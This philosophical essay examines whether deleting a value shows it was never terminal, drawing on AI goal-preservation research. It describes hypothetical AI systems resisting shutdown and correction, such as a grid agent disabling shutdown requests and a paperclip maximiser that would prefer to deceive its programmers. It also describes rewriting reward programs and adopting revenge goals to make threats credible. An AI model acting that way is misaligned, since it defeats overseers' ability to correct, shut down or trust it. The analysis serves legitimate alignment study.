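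The rats may not even enjoy what they are working for. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the motivation to go after it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he attributes liking to a small, fragile brain circuit and wanting to a much larger and more robust system that uses the chemical dopamine. He suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

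Researchers can change how much an animal wants a reward without changing how much it likes it. Raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more of it and work harder to get it, while blocking dopamine does the opposite. But according to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, changing dopamine doesn't reliably change how much animals or people like the reward. Addiction can also separate wanting from liking. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes addicts who want a drug intensely long after it has stopped giving them pleasure, even though they know it harms them.

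This counts against the view that people pursue everything for the pleasure it brings, since an addict can be desperate for something that no longer brings them any pleasure. Pinyaka might reply that he said reward, not pleasure, and that by reward he meant whatever the wanting system produces. But then his claim would be that people want only what their wanting system makes them want. That is true of both the addict and the mother, and it leaves open whether the mother wants her son's safety or a feeling.

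Berridge's work doesn't show that the mother's desire is terminal, either. He puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that "wanting" is a craving set off by cues for a reward, such as the smell of a bakery, while ordinary wanting has a goal that a person could state. A mother's desire for her son to grow up healthy is ordinary wanting, so we can't learn much from experiments on cravings about what it is ultimately for.

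### A tangle with no ends

The commenter who defined terminal goals for machines thought that humans might have only instrumental goals, connected in circles or in a messy "spaghetti-network", or might have no goals at all, only behaviours.

The usual argument against this is that a chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. You want to go to Main Street to reach the espresso bar, and you want to reach the bar to get an espresso. If every desire depended on another, the chain would go on forever or loop back to its start. The commenter accepts the loop, so the question is whether desires can motivate anyone when each is only a means to the next.

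In Yudkowsky's model of a decision it can't. Suppose a man works only to support his family, wants his family only because they keep him healthy, and wants to be healthy only so that he can work. Suppose each step succeeds with probability 0.9. The value of work is then 0.9 times the value of his family, which is 0.9 times the value of health, which is 0.9 times the value of work:

$$v(\text{work}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times v(\text{work}) = 0.729\,v(\text{work})$$

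Only zero equals 0.729 times itself, so none of the three is worth anything to him. If every step were certain to succeed, any number would fit, so nothing would determine how much he cared. But if he enjoys his family's company even slightly for its own sake, all three have some value.

But people may not work like the model. Yudkowsky himself thought that the human brain fails to keep means and ends apart, and holds a "mishmash" of things that seem valuable under various conditions. The man may have started working for his family's sake and now go in every morning without connecting the job to them. The psychologists Gęsiarz and Crockett argue that some helping comes from habit. Someone who has been rewarded for helping may keep helping when there is no reward to expect, without any ultimate desire behind it.

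If the commenter is right, Pinyaka's moral values aren't terminal, but neither is his wish to avoid feeling horrible. He then couldn't say that his morality really serves that wish. He also couldn't be sure that switching off the guilt would make him willing to build the machine, because his refusal might depend just as much on habit, his affection for particular children and his idea of the sort of person he is.

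## How a self-modifying agent judges a change to its values

In the second premise of the argument, Pinyaka predicts that an agent able to edit its own mind would remove the value if it saw a reason to. The agent would have to find that reason persuasive before the edit, while it still has the value. For example, a man deciding whether to delete his aversion to killing still has that aversion.

AI researchers have studied this kind of decision closely, because a machine that can rewrite its own code might also be able to rewrite its goals. The agents in their models are much simpler than people, but we can see exactly what such an agent values for its own sake and work out whether it would delete that value.

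### Gandhi and the pill

Writers on LessWrong often explain the problem with a story about Gandhi, who is offered a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. In Scott Alexander's version, *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), he is also offered a million dollars to take it, and he still refuses. He doesn't want people to die, and he knows that they would if he took the pill. Telling him that he'd feel no remorse afterwards wouldn't help, because he judges the pill by the pacifist values he has now, even if the murderer he became might be content.

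The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect their goals in this way unless their makers did something to stop it. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that the best way to maximise your utility is to maximise that utility and not some other one. If a machine that loved books let an arsonist give it the goal of burning them, it would then work against what it had wanted. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives a milder example, in which a chess robot resists a change that would make it want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

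Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a present reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He calls this goal-content integrity and applies it only to final goals. Agents often drop subgoals as they learn more.

On this account, the agent protects its terminal value as a means to what it values. Gandhi wants people to live, and his pacifism helps keep them alive, so he guards it without needing a separate wish to be a pacifist. The mother reasons the same way when she keeps her love for her son because it gets her out of bed when he cries. Such an agent will therefore give up a value whenever keeping it stops being useful for what it values.

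### An action that also picks the next goal

Omohundro's argument leaves open which machines would reason like Gandhi. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, answered this with a mathematical model. An agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the agent acts again. In the usual version of the model, an action affects only the outside world. Everitt and colleagues gave each action a second part:

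$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\; u_{t+1})$$

Here $\check{a}_t$ is what the agent does in the world at step *t*, such as moving a knight, and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function it will have at the next step. If it picks the function it already has, its goal stays the same. Otherwise, it acts on a different goal at the next step. The agent can make any change at any step, which is more power than a real machine is likely to have. Everitt and colleagues chose this because if an agent with unlimited power to edit itself keeps its goal, an agent with less power will too.

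The agent chooses an action by predicting what will follow from each option and scoring the result. Once it can change its goal, its designer has to settle two questions that didn't matter before. The first is whether the agent, when it predicts its later actions, accounts for the fact that it will be following the new goal. The second is whether it scores the future by its current goal or by the goal it will have then.

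Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent according to how they handle this. A realistic agent predicts that it will act on the new goal, but it scores the outcome by the present one. If $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step *k*, the value it gives to an action is

$$Q^{\text{re}}(a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The label "re" on the expectation means that the prediction takes into account how the edit will affect the agent's own behaviour. The function inside the sum is always $u_t$, the one the agent has while it is deciding.

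A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then, so $u_{k+1}$ replaces $u_t$ inside the sum. An ignorant agent, like the realistic agent, scores every step by its present utility function, but it predicts that changing that function won't change its behavior.

Their main example is a general-purpose AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, the AI can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. The following figures are invented and ignore discounting. Over the next ten games, an agent that keeps its goal will win 6. An agent that switches will no longer care how it plays and will win only 0.5 on average, but its new function will give it 1 point per game, or 10 in all.

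| Agent | Value it gives to keeping its goal | Value it gives to switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent compares 6 points with 10 and types the command. The realistic agent sees that it would win 0.5 games after the switch. It knows its later self would award itself 10 points, but points from the new function have no value under the old one, so it keeps playing.

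The ignorant agent wants to win games and gives no weight to the easy 10 points. It expects to keep playing well after the switch, so it predicts 6 wins either way and has no preference about switching. If it happens to type the command, it will win 0.5 games instead of the 6 it expected.

Pinyaka's laser machine is a hedonistic agent, and his prediction is right for such machines. The hedonistic chess machine wanted a high score from whichever function it had at the time, so it never wanted to win for its own sake. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) draw the same conclusion about a machine that tampers with the memory unit that records its success.

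So the editing test gives the right answer for the hedonistic agent, whose readiness to delete the goal shows what it was after. The test can fail for the ignorant agent, which may misunderstand what deletion does and so delete a goal it was pursuing for its own sake. A person could make the same mistake by agreeing to lose his aversion to killing on the assumption that he would keep behaving decently out of habit.

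### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. Theorem 14 shows that the hedonistic agent, by its own scoring, can do no better than switch at every step to the utility function that always returns 1. This gives the largest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent. It therefore has no reason to avoid a harmful change, and might damage its own circuits without expecting to behave any differently.

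Theorem 16 supports Omohundro. If a realistic agent starts with the best possible plan for its original utility function, every later version of it will also act as well as possible by that function. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new version of itself that would act worse, by the original utility function, after some possible next observation. It could take the same action in the world without adopting the new version. That would do at least as well after every observation and better after one of them, so its expected value is higher. The agent therefore never picks the worse version, and the same reasoning applies at the following step.

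Everitt and colleagues admit that part of this is "nearly tautological", since they defined the realistic agent as one that seeks the best future by its present goal. Their analysis is still useful because it identifies what makes an agent preserve its goal. The agent must foresee how an edit will change its behaviour and judge the result by its current goal. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee the change, and the hedonistic agent doesn't judge the result by its current goal.

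Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) had already proved a weaker version. Its agent also chooses its next way of acting along with each action, and it never changes itself. But Hibbard assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, since he saw no reason for it to do so otherwise. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and let the agent break ties either way. They point out that Hibbard's result would hold even for an ignorant agent. In the chess example, an ignorant agent that required a strict improvement would rate both options 6 and keep its goal without understanding the danger.

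Theorem 16 still allows a realistic agent to rewrite itself, for example to make its code faster, as long as it goes on doing equally well by its original goal. The guarantee is also limited to situations that can arise as the agent carries out its plan. Suppose a chess machine also wants, for its own sake, to be kind to dragons, and is certain it will never meet one. Deleting that want would change nothing it expects to happen, so it might or might not delete it. This is the closest the model comes to removing a value for no reason, and it can happen only when the value makes no difference to what the agent expects. Pinyaka's aversion to killing is different because he lives among people.

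The theorem also doesn't stop the agent from cheating. In Everitt and colleagues' example, the chess machine's original goal is to receive a high reward from the chess program. A realistic version won't rewrite that goal, but it might rewrite the chess program so that it rewards lost games. The agent protects the goal it has, which may not be the one its designers intended. Hibbard proposed defining goals over the agent's own model of the world, and used his dogs to explain the idea. Someone who cared only about seeing happy dogs could watch a film. When Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, he judges how happy they are from what he believes about them, and because he cares about them, he avoids delusions that would distort those beliefs.

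### A goal that accepts correction

Everitt and colleagues list, as one of the faults of a realistic agent, that it will resist its designers' attempts to correct its goal if that goal is wrong. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) shows that designers can avoid this problem by changing how the agent scores its choices. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes made through an approved channel.

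In the example, an agent on a simple grid wants to reach a target, and on the way it must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and ignores any request. If its designers forbid it to refuse, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it stays near the tile and tries to trigger requests.

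Hudson's solution first gives the agent a way to refuse requests without penalty, which makes the detour to the button a waste of time. It then gives the agent a new goal, which rewards each route as if the agent had refused all requests, whether or not it does, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent also considers only the reward for its present choice, so it loses nothing if its goal changes later.

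Here are some invented values for the four options, with a bonus of 1:

| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 8 | 9 |

The agent goes straight and refuses under the original goal, but goes straight and accepts under the transformed one, as its designers wanted. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal that isn't itself about which goals the agent has. Hudson also found that it worked in grid experiments where standard training produced agents that avoided correction.

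Agents that plan ahead using their current goal preserve that goal, but designers can build agents that do not. Hudson's agent lets someone replace its goal because of the bonus and because it plans only for the short term. From the fact that it accepted the change, an observer could infer very little about why it had been heading for the target.

### When keeping a goal defeats it

A realistic agent is more like Gandhi than like Pinyaka, but it will still sometimes delete something it wants for its own sake. Omohundro mentioned an extreme case in his talk, a machine whose only goal is to maximise the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. Its best option is to overwrite that function with one that always gives zero. Because the goal it deletes is its only one, that goal can't have been a means to anything else, yet the editing test would still classify it as non-terminal.

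Nobody is likely to build such a machine, and Omohundro called the case obscure. Bostrom's exceptions to goal preservation include a more human version, in which an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion. It would have a reason to change whatever stood in the way.

Another of his exceptions is storage, since every part of a utility function takes up memory and some parts may never matter. Suppose a machine values protecting any life it finds on a distant moon at 1,000 points, but its chance of finding any is one in a million. Keeping that concern is worth 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 points. If the memory would be worth 0.01 points in other uses, the machine will delete the concern, even though it cared about life on the moon for its own sake.

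The remaining exceptions involve other agents, and are the most likely to matter in practice. Others may be able to see what an agent wants and treat it accordingly, or they may prefer it to have different goals. Miller and colleagues begin their paper with a story about a machine that wants only to make paperclips. Its programmers are thinking of switching it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would see that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

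Suppose, for illustration, that the unreformed machine has a 90% chance of being switched off by the programmers before it makes any paperclips, and otherwise makes 1,000. Its expected total is then 100. The reformed machine is certain to survive but spends half its effort on the programmers, so it makes 500. The machine judges the change by its original goal, and makes it because 500 paperclips are better than 100.

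In the story, the machine would have preferred to fool the programmers by acting as if it cared about them while keeping its original goal. But if the programmers can inspect its code, only a real change will satisfy them. The case therefore doesn't contradict Theorem 16, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the world responds only to what the agent does and never to the edit itself. Hibbard also assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program.

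Threats work in the same way. Suppose a machine threatens to do something that would leave it worse off. Its opponent can see this and ignores the threat. If the machine visibly adds a desire for revenge to its goals, the threat becomes believable, and the machine may never have to carry it out. Omohundro credited this exception to Carl Shulman. The machine acquires this desire as a means of protection, but it then wants revenge for its own sake, much as Schmidtz's Kate came to care about surgery itself.

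A threat can also make an agent give up a goal. Imagine that a paperclip maximiser has made 1,000 paperclips when a much stronger machine arrives. This machine can read the maximiser's code and will destroy both the maximiser and its paperclips unless the maximiser stops caring about paperclips. A pure paperclip maximiser will therefore give up its goal, because 1,000 paperclips survive if it does and none survive if it doesn't.

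The machine gives up its concern for paperclips because it cares about paperclips, just as the mother presses the switch for her son's sake. Many agents would care more about their own survival, but this one gives its own survival no weight. If the newcomer had offered to spare the machine and melt the paperclips, the machine would have had no reason to agree.

How much of its original goal an agent keeps may therefore depend on how much competition it faces. Miller and colleagues expect a machine far more powerful than anything around it to leave its goal unchanged. They expect one with a few serious rivals to make some changes, and one that must constantly compete for survival to abandon nearly everything it started with. An isolated paperclip maximiser and one surrounded by rivals could start with the same utility function and want paperclips in the same way, but the editing test would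 count that want as terminal only in the isolated one.

### The forest and the river

In most of these cases the agent has one goal and gives it up because doing so serves that goal. People have many values, and Pinyaka would probably remove one for the sake of another. A realistic agent with two terminal values can do that too.

Suppose a machine looks after a forest and a river, and wants both to be healthy for their own sake. It counts one point for every hectare of healthy forest and one for every kilometre of clean river. A neighbour who can read the machine's code would let it manage his large, neglected wood, but only if it didn't care about the river, because he is afraid that it would divert his streams.

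| | Forest | River | Total by its present values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both concerns | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Delete the concern for the river | 90 | 5 | 95 |

The machine compares 60 with 95 and deletes its concern for the river. From then on it looks after trees, and only 5 kilometres of the river stay clean without its help.

Yet the machine cared about the river throughout the decision. It subtracted the 15 kilometres of clean river it would lose from the 50 hectares of forest it would gain. If the neighbour's wood had been smaller, so that the deal brought the forest to only 50 hectares, the machine would have compared 60 with 50 + 5 = 55 and refused. A machine that cared only about the forest would have accepted, since 50 is more than 40.

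The river wasn't a means to the forest either, because a cleaner river doesn't give the machine any more trees. The river goal also meets the unnamed commenter's definition of a terminal goal for machines, since the river score refers only to the river.

This machine would remove the value if it had the power and a reason to, yet the value is still terminal. Pinyaka's second premise is true of the machine but his conclusion is false, so the editing test must be wrong. Human cases such as the unwilling addict led to the same result, but there we had to interpret what the person wanted. The machine's values are in its code, so we can calculate what it would do.

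A supporter of the test who said that the river can't have mattered much would again be making a point about weight. If the machine counted each kilometre of river as 3 points, it would still delete the concern, by 105 to 100. At 4 points, it would keep the concern, by 120 to 110. It would be strange to say that this one-point increase turns the river from a means into an end.

### Stability belongs to the whole set

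The original machine's values lacked what AI researchers call reflective stability. A set of values is reflectively stable if an agent that holds the whole set would choose not to change it.

We can't tell whether a set of values is stable by checking each value separately. A machine that has only the concern for the forest will keep it, since the neighbour already approves of it. A machine that has only the concern for the river will keep that too, because otherwise only 5 kilometres would stay clean. But a machine that has both concerns, next to that same neighbour, will delete one of them.

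Stability also depends on circumstances. If the neighbour moved away or couldn't read the code, the machine would have no reason to stop caring about the river, and the same values would then be stable.

Humans may rarely have stable sets of values. Bostrom notes that people's goals can be inconsistent, and that some people might want to change a few to reduce the conflict. People also knowingly take on new goals. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. They may want to be the sort of person who cares about somebody in that way, or they may want to experience being a parent and accept that their values will change. Bostrom also thinks that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are.

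If Pinyaka would really delete his aversion to killing because it got in the way of pleasant experiences, that shows only that his values, taken together, aren't stable.

He may be wrong about what he would do, though. If he dislikes killing because he doesn't want people to die, then before the edit he has to count the deaths that might follow it, as Gandhi does. For the price of Lumifer's pleasure machine, those deaths would include babies. He could delete the aversion more easily if he were going to live alone on an island, where it would save nobody. So the answer depends on what he expects to happen after the edit, and how much of it he minds now. (Whether he would be making a mistake if he dropped the value anyway is a separate question.)

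### One pill at a time

Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him a murderer. In the second half of his story, Alexander offers Gandhi a weaker pill, which would lower his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent and comes with the same million dollars. This looks like a good deal, because a man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's pacifism is very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives. Gandhi accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

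The original Gandhi might settle for five pills, thinking that 95 per cent is the lowest level at which he could be sure of keeping to his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill will be at 95 per cent. He cares a little less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90. If every Gandhi is willing to drop five more points, each will take five more pills than the one before him wanted, until the final Gandhi is violent.

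Gandhi never held his pacifism as a means to money. He accepted each pill because the loss was small and the money could do some good, just as the forest machine accepted a smaller river. If we offer him the whole change at once, he keeps his pacifism and it passes the editing test, but if we split the change into a hundred pills, he loses his pacifism and it fails. Whether he wanted people to live for their own sake doesn't depend on the size of the pills.

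The original Gandhi makes the same error as the ignorant agent. He plans to stop at 95 and assumes he will still follow that plan when he gets there. A realistic Gandhi would predict what each later Gandhi will do. Suppose each of them wants the money but will accept a total drop of no more than five points from his own level, and each knows how the others will choose. We can then work backwards from zero. A Gandhi at 5 will take all the remaining pills, since he loses only five points. A Gandhi at 6 stops, because one more pill would put him at 5 and he would then go all the way to zero, a drop of six. Anyone between 7 and 11 can therefore count on stopping at 6. By the same reasoning, the other stopping points are 12, 18 and so on up to 96. A realistic Gandhi who starts at 100 therefore takes four pills, collects four million dollars and stops.

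No real person could rely on such exact predictions, and if one Gandhi misjudged the next, the slide could begin again. Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit to a limit in advance. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most precious possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, because everyone can recognise it as the obvious place to stop. The later Gandhi would want to move the fence to 90, but he would be even less willing to break his oath or lose his possessions.

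Alexander sees the same pattern in his own evenings. He means to stop playing the computer game *Civilization* at midnight so that he can sleep before work. But at midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and they seem so again every ten minutes until sunrise. The passing of time changes what he wants most, as the pills do.

Machines that judge their options slightly wrongly could slide in a similar way. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took the model that Everitt and colleagues had used and gave the agent small flaws. In one version, the agent doesn't always pick the best action, but it never picks one that looks worse than the best by more than a small amount ε. They prove that after *t* steps of possible self-modification, the loss in the value of its future, by its original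 goal, can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The cause is discounting. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so that a perfect future is worth 10 points, and the agent tolerates errors of 0.01. If an edit would do no harm for 66 steps and then ruin everything, the agent would lose 10 points when the ruin came, but discounted to today that loss is only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or a little under 0.01. The agent may therefore accept the edit and lose all future value 66 steps later. An agent that couldn't modify itself would go on making small errors, but each new decision would still aim at the original goal.

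Errors of knowledge don't build up like this. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent always picks the action it believes is best, but misjudges the value of each outcome by up to ε, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. With the same figures and ε = 0.01, that is 0.2 points. The agent keeps protecting its slightly mistaken goal and doesn't replace it with a worse one.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. They also assume that nobody steps in to correct the agent. But an agent with a small tolerance for error could lose a value it held entirely for its own sake, without ever preferring a future without it.

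## Whether it is irrational to abandon a terminal goal

The forest machine gained something by deleting its concern for the river, but an agent might also delete a terminal goal and get nothing it wanted in return. Most writers on AI, including Tarsney (2025) in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, would call this a mistake because it makes the agent less likely to get what it wanted.

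If this is right, the editing test is at least roughly correct. A rational agent would keep each of its terminal goals unless another goal outweighed it. An agent that calmly dropped one without such a reason would be either irrational or wrong about what it had wanted. The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler have argued that such an agent might be neither.

### The timing problem

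People are instrumentally rational to the extent that they adopt suitable means to their ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, call this means-rationality. They contrast it with ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. If a man wants to count every blade of grass in his garden and buys a notebook and a magnifying glass to do it, he is means-rational even if he has no good reason to count grass.

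Omohundro and Bostrom rely on means-rationality when they predict that advanced AI systems will protect their goals. They want the prediction to hold whatever an AI's goals are, including goals that no amount of reasoning would recommend. So the question is whether an agent that drops a goal must fail to take suitable means to something. Southan, Ward and Semler think it need not, and their argument runs roughly like this:

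1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. It requires nothing for the sake of goals the agent doesn't have.
3. Before the agent drops a goal, it can do everything else the goal calls for at the time.
4. After the agent drops the goal, the goal is no longer its own.
5. So there is no moment at which the agent fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

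They call this the timing problem, because anyone who says the agent was irrational has to say when.

Southan, answering readers' objections online, agreed that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually instrumentally rational. He denied only that instrumental rationality requires keeping it. The argument also doesn't imply that AI systems will drop their goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to study agents whose intrinsic desires are picked at random, and finds that instrumental rationality still biases them towards preserving those desires. Southan could accept that most such agents would do better by keeping their desires, but he would deny that agents that gave theirs up had violated a rule of instrumental rationality.

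An agent may also have reasons of well-being or morality to keep a goal. Southan imagined the last human on Earth giving up his aim of having consistent values and becoming inconsistent. If consistency was good for him, he has made a mistake about his own well-being, but not about means. Someone who believes that killing is wrong may likewise have a moral reason not to turn himself into a killer, which could be why Gandhi's refusal of the pill seems so obviously right. But Omohundro and Bostrom can't appeal to morality or well-being, because they want their conclusion to cover machines that have neither.

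### Marian's wall

Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. On the first day she has a button marked "preserve goal". She knows that if she doesn't press it, she will wake up the next morning with no interest in the wall. She paints half the wall and goes to bed without pressing the button. On the second day the wall stays half-painted.

By the argument above, Marian was never irrational. She painted on the first day, when she had the goal, and didn't paint on the second because she no longer had any goal that painting would have served.

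Critics reply that she was irrational on the first day, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue, and she knew it wouldn't be unless she pressed. This looks like an ordinary failure to take a necessary means, no different from failing to buy enough paint.

Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure today that she will lack what she needs tomorrow. If she gave away her paint, she would wake up wanting a blue wall and have nothing to paint it with. But they make an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself. Without the goal, she won't have failed by leaving the wall unfinished, because that is a failure only for someone who wants it finished.

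This answer judges Marian by whether she fails to achieve her goal, but the requirement was to take the means to it. A student who wants to pass an exam, knows she must revise and watches television instead is irrational that evening, even if the examiners lose the papers and pass everyone. If she revises hard and fails because the questions were unfair, she has not been irrational. So Marian may still have made a mistake on the first day, even though nobody is disappointed on the second.

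Her mistake is easier to see if we change the timing. Suppose the button stops working at five in the afternoon and her goal fades at midnight. At six she is still painting, still wants a blue wall, and knows she has missed her only chance to get one. She couldn't explain her failure to press the button by saying that she no longer cared.

The exception also seems to cover too much. Suppose Marian will die in the night unless she takes a pill, and nobody else will finish the wall. If she doesn't take it, she won't be alive on the second day to fail at anything. By the same reasoning, she wouldn't have been irrational, at least as far as the wall is concerned. Yet staying alive is the standard example of a means to almost any goal. It is more natural to conclude that the reasoning is wrong, though some people might conclude instead that the case for self-preservation is weaker than it looked.

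Many philosophers think means-rationality forbids only intending an end while believing that some step is necessary for it and not intending to take that step. A person can meet this requirement by intending to take the step or by giving up the end. Someone who intends to learn Italian, and sees that she would have to take evening classes, can stop intending to learn Italian. She may be fickle, but she doesn't violate the requirement, because she no longer has the end.

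Marian's case is different because after deciding to give up the end, she keeps it for the rest of the day and lets something else remove it overnight. Editing one's mind would usually work that way too. A person can drop a plan just by deciding to, but as Frankfurt pointed out, a mother can't drop her love for her son like that. She would have to press a switch, and she would still love him until it worked. The timing problem is therefore weakest for the deep values that people would need a device to remove, which are the ones pinyaka was writing about.

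Marian might still reasonably leave the button alone if pressing it set off an alarm that woke her baby. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which cites the timing paper among the criticisms of arguments like Bostrom's, argues that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together. The objection to Marian likewise applies only if she has no other goal that weighs against the wall.

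### Today's values or each day's own

Several critics suspected that the argument worked only for very short-sighted agents. Suppose a machine counts only the paperclips that will exist after its next action. It can take one of two actions, each of which makes 10 paperclips, but one also changes its goal to baking cakes. The machine has no reason to prefer either. Now suppose it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, and expects to make 10 a day for another five days if its goal stays the same. It would keep its goal, because that would produce 60 paperclips instead of 10.

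Southan answered that short-sightedness had nothing to do with it, because an agent could look as far ahead as it liked and foresee that it would no longer have the goal. Its forecast would include the unmade paperclips, but they wouldn't count as a failure to achieve anything the agent wanted by then.

So the disagreement is about whose values should score the future. Write $s_t$ for the state of the world on day *t*, $V_0$ for the agent's values today, and $V_t$ for the values it will have on day *t*. An agent could try to maximise either of these:

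$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\right] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\right]$$

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent uses the formula on the left, as Gandhi does when he decides whether to take the pill. Their hedonistic agent uses the one on the right.

Neither formula quite captures what Southan meant. He said that dropping a goal need not satisfy anything, and that his point was only that it doesn't leave anything unsatisfied. That suggests counting the times when an agent has a goal and fails at it. Suppose a finished blue wall is worth 10 to Marian today, and that if she loses her interest in it she will take up gardening instead. With some invented figures for the garden, her options look like this:

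| How Marian judges the future | Press the button | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| By today's values | 10 | 0 |
| By each day's own values, if a day's gardening is worth 3 | 10 | 3 |
| By each day's own values, if a day's gardening is worth 12 | 10 | 12 |
| By failures at goals she has at the time | 0 failures | 0 failures |

Only the last row gives Marian no reason to prefer either pressing the button or leaving it alone. But if she tried to minimize her failures, she would have a reason to drop her goal of painting the wall. If there were a one in ten chance of rain ruining the paint, pressing the button would carry 0.1 expected failures and leaving it alone would carry none. By that standard, her best policy would be to want nothing at all. Southan and his co-authors don't recommend this. They treat the absence of failure as making it permissible for Marian to drop her goal, which leaves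 open whether she should.

In decision theory, the usual standard is the formula on the left. Tarsney models an instrumentally rational agent with a decision tree that branches at each choice and each chance event and ends in a set of final outcomes. The agent ranks those outcomes with one utility function and chooses whatever leads to the best ones on average. Tarsney says this is an assumption about instrumental rationality and leaves the content of the agent's goals open. We can put Marian into such a tree by treating what she does after losing her goal as an event she predicts. One branch ends in a blue wall and the other in half a blue wall, and she chooses between them by her present ranking.

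So anyone who defines instrumental rationality as maximising expected utility has already rejected the timing problem. The paper's defenders could reply that they dispute this definition. They start from the weaker idea that an agent with an end should take the means to it, and ask how much follows. But even this idea seems to imply that Marian was irrational, since she had the end when she declined the means.

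Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal, roughly, if it makes the goal more likely to come about. Pressing the button certainly makes a blue wall more likely, but it may not make Marian more likely to succeed at whatever goals she then has. Her goal is the blue wall. That is why she bought blue paint, and she probably never thought about how often she achieves her goals.

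### What counts as a terminal goal

Southan defined a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and a terminal goal as any goal that isn't instrumental. Some critics used the term more narrowly. For them, having a terminal goal means caring about something the way Gandhi cares about murder or an egoist cares about his own pleasure, and this includes caring now about how the future will go. On their definition, an agent that saw no loss in dropping its goal never had a terminal one.

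Southan thought this definition was too narrow, since a superintelligent machine might not care about things the way humans do. He described an altruist called Ally, an egoist called Egon and a machine whose terminal goal is to destroy buildings. Ally and Egon may relate to their goals differently from the machine, but Southan doubted that any explanation of why Ally and Egon ought to protect their goals would convince him.

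One critic objected that a goal nobody desires isn't really a goal. An employee who tells his boss he has a goal of finishing a report, but has no desire to finish it, is more or less lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers have similarly suggested that a tendency to be instrumentally rational is part of what makes a state of mind an intention or a desire at all. Southan agreed that anyone challenging his argument should look at what it means to have a goal.

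The two definitions may matter less than they seem to, because much of the disagreement is about the content of a particular goal. The paper's defenders also use the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. A critic counted this as a failure because she was offered cake and didn't eat it, but Southan disagreed because she no longer had the goal by Tuesday. He admitted that cake wasn't the best case, but most people would probably side with him, and it is hard to see what Ronya has lost.

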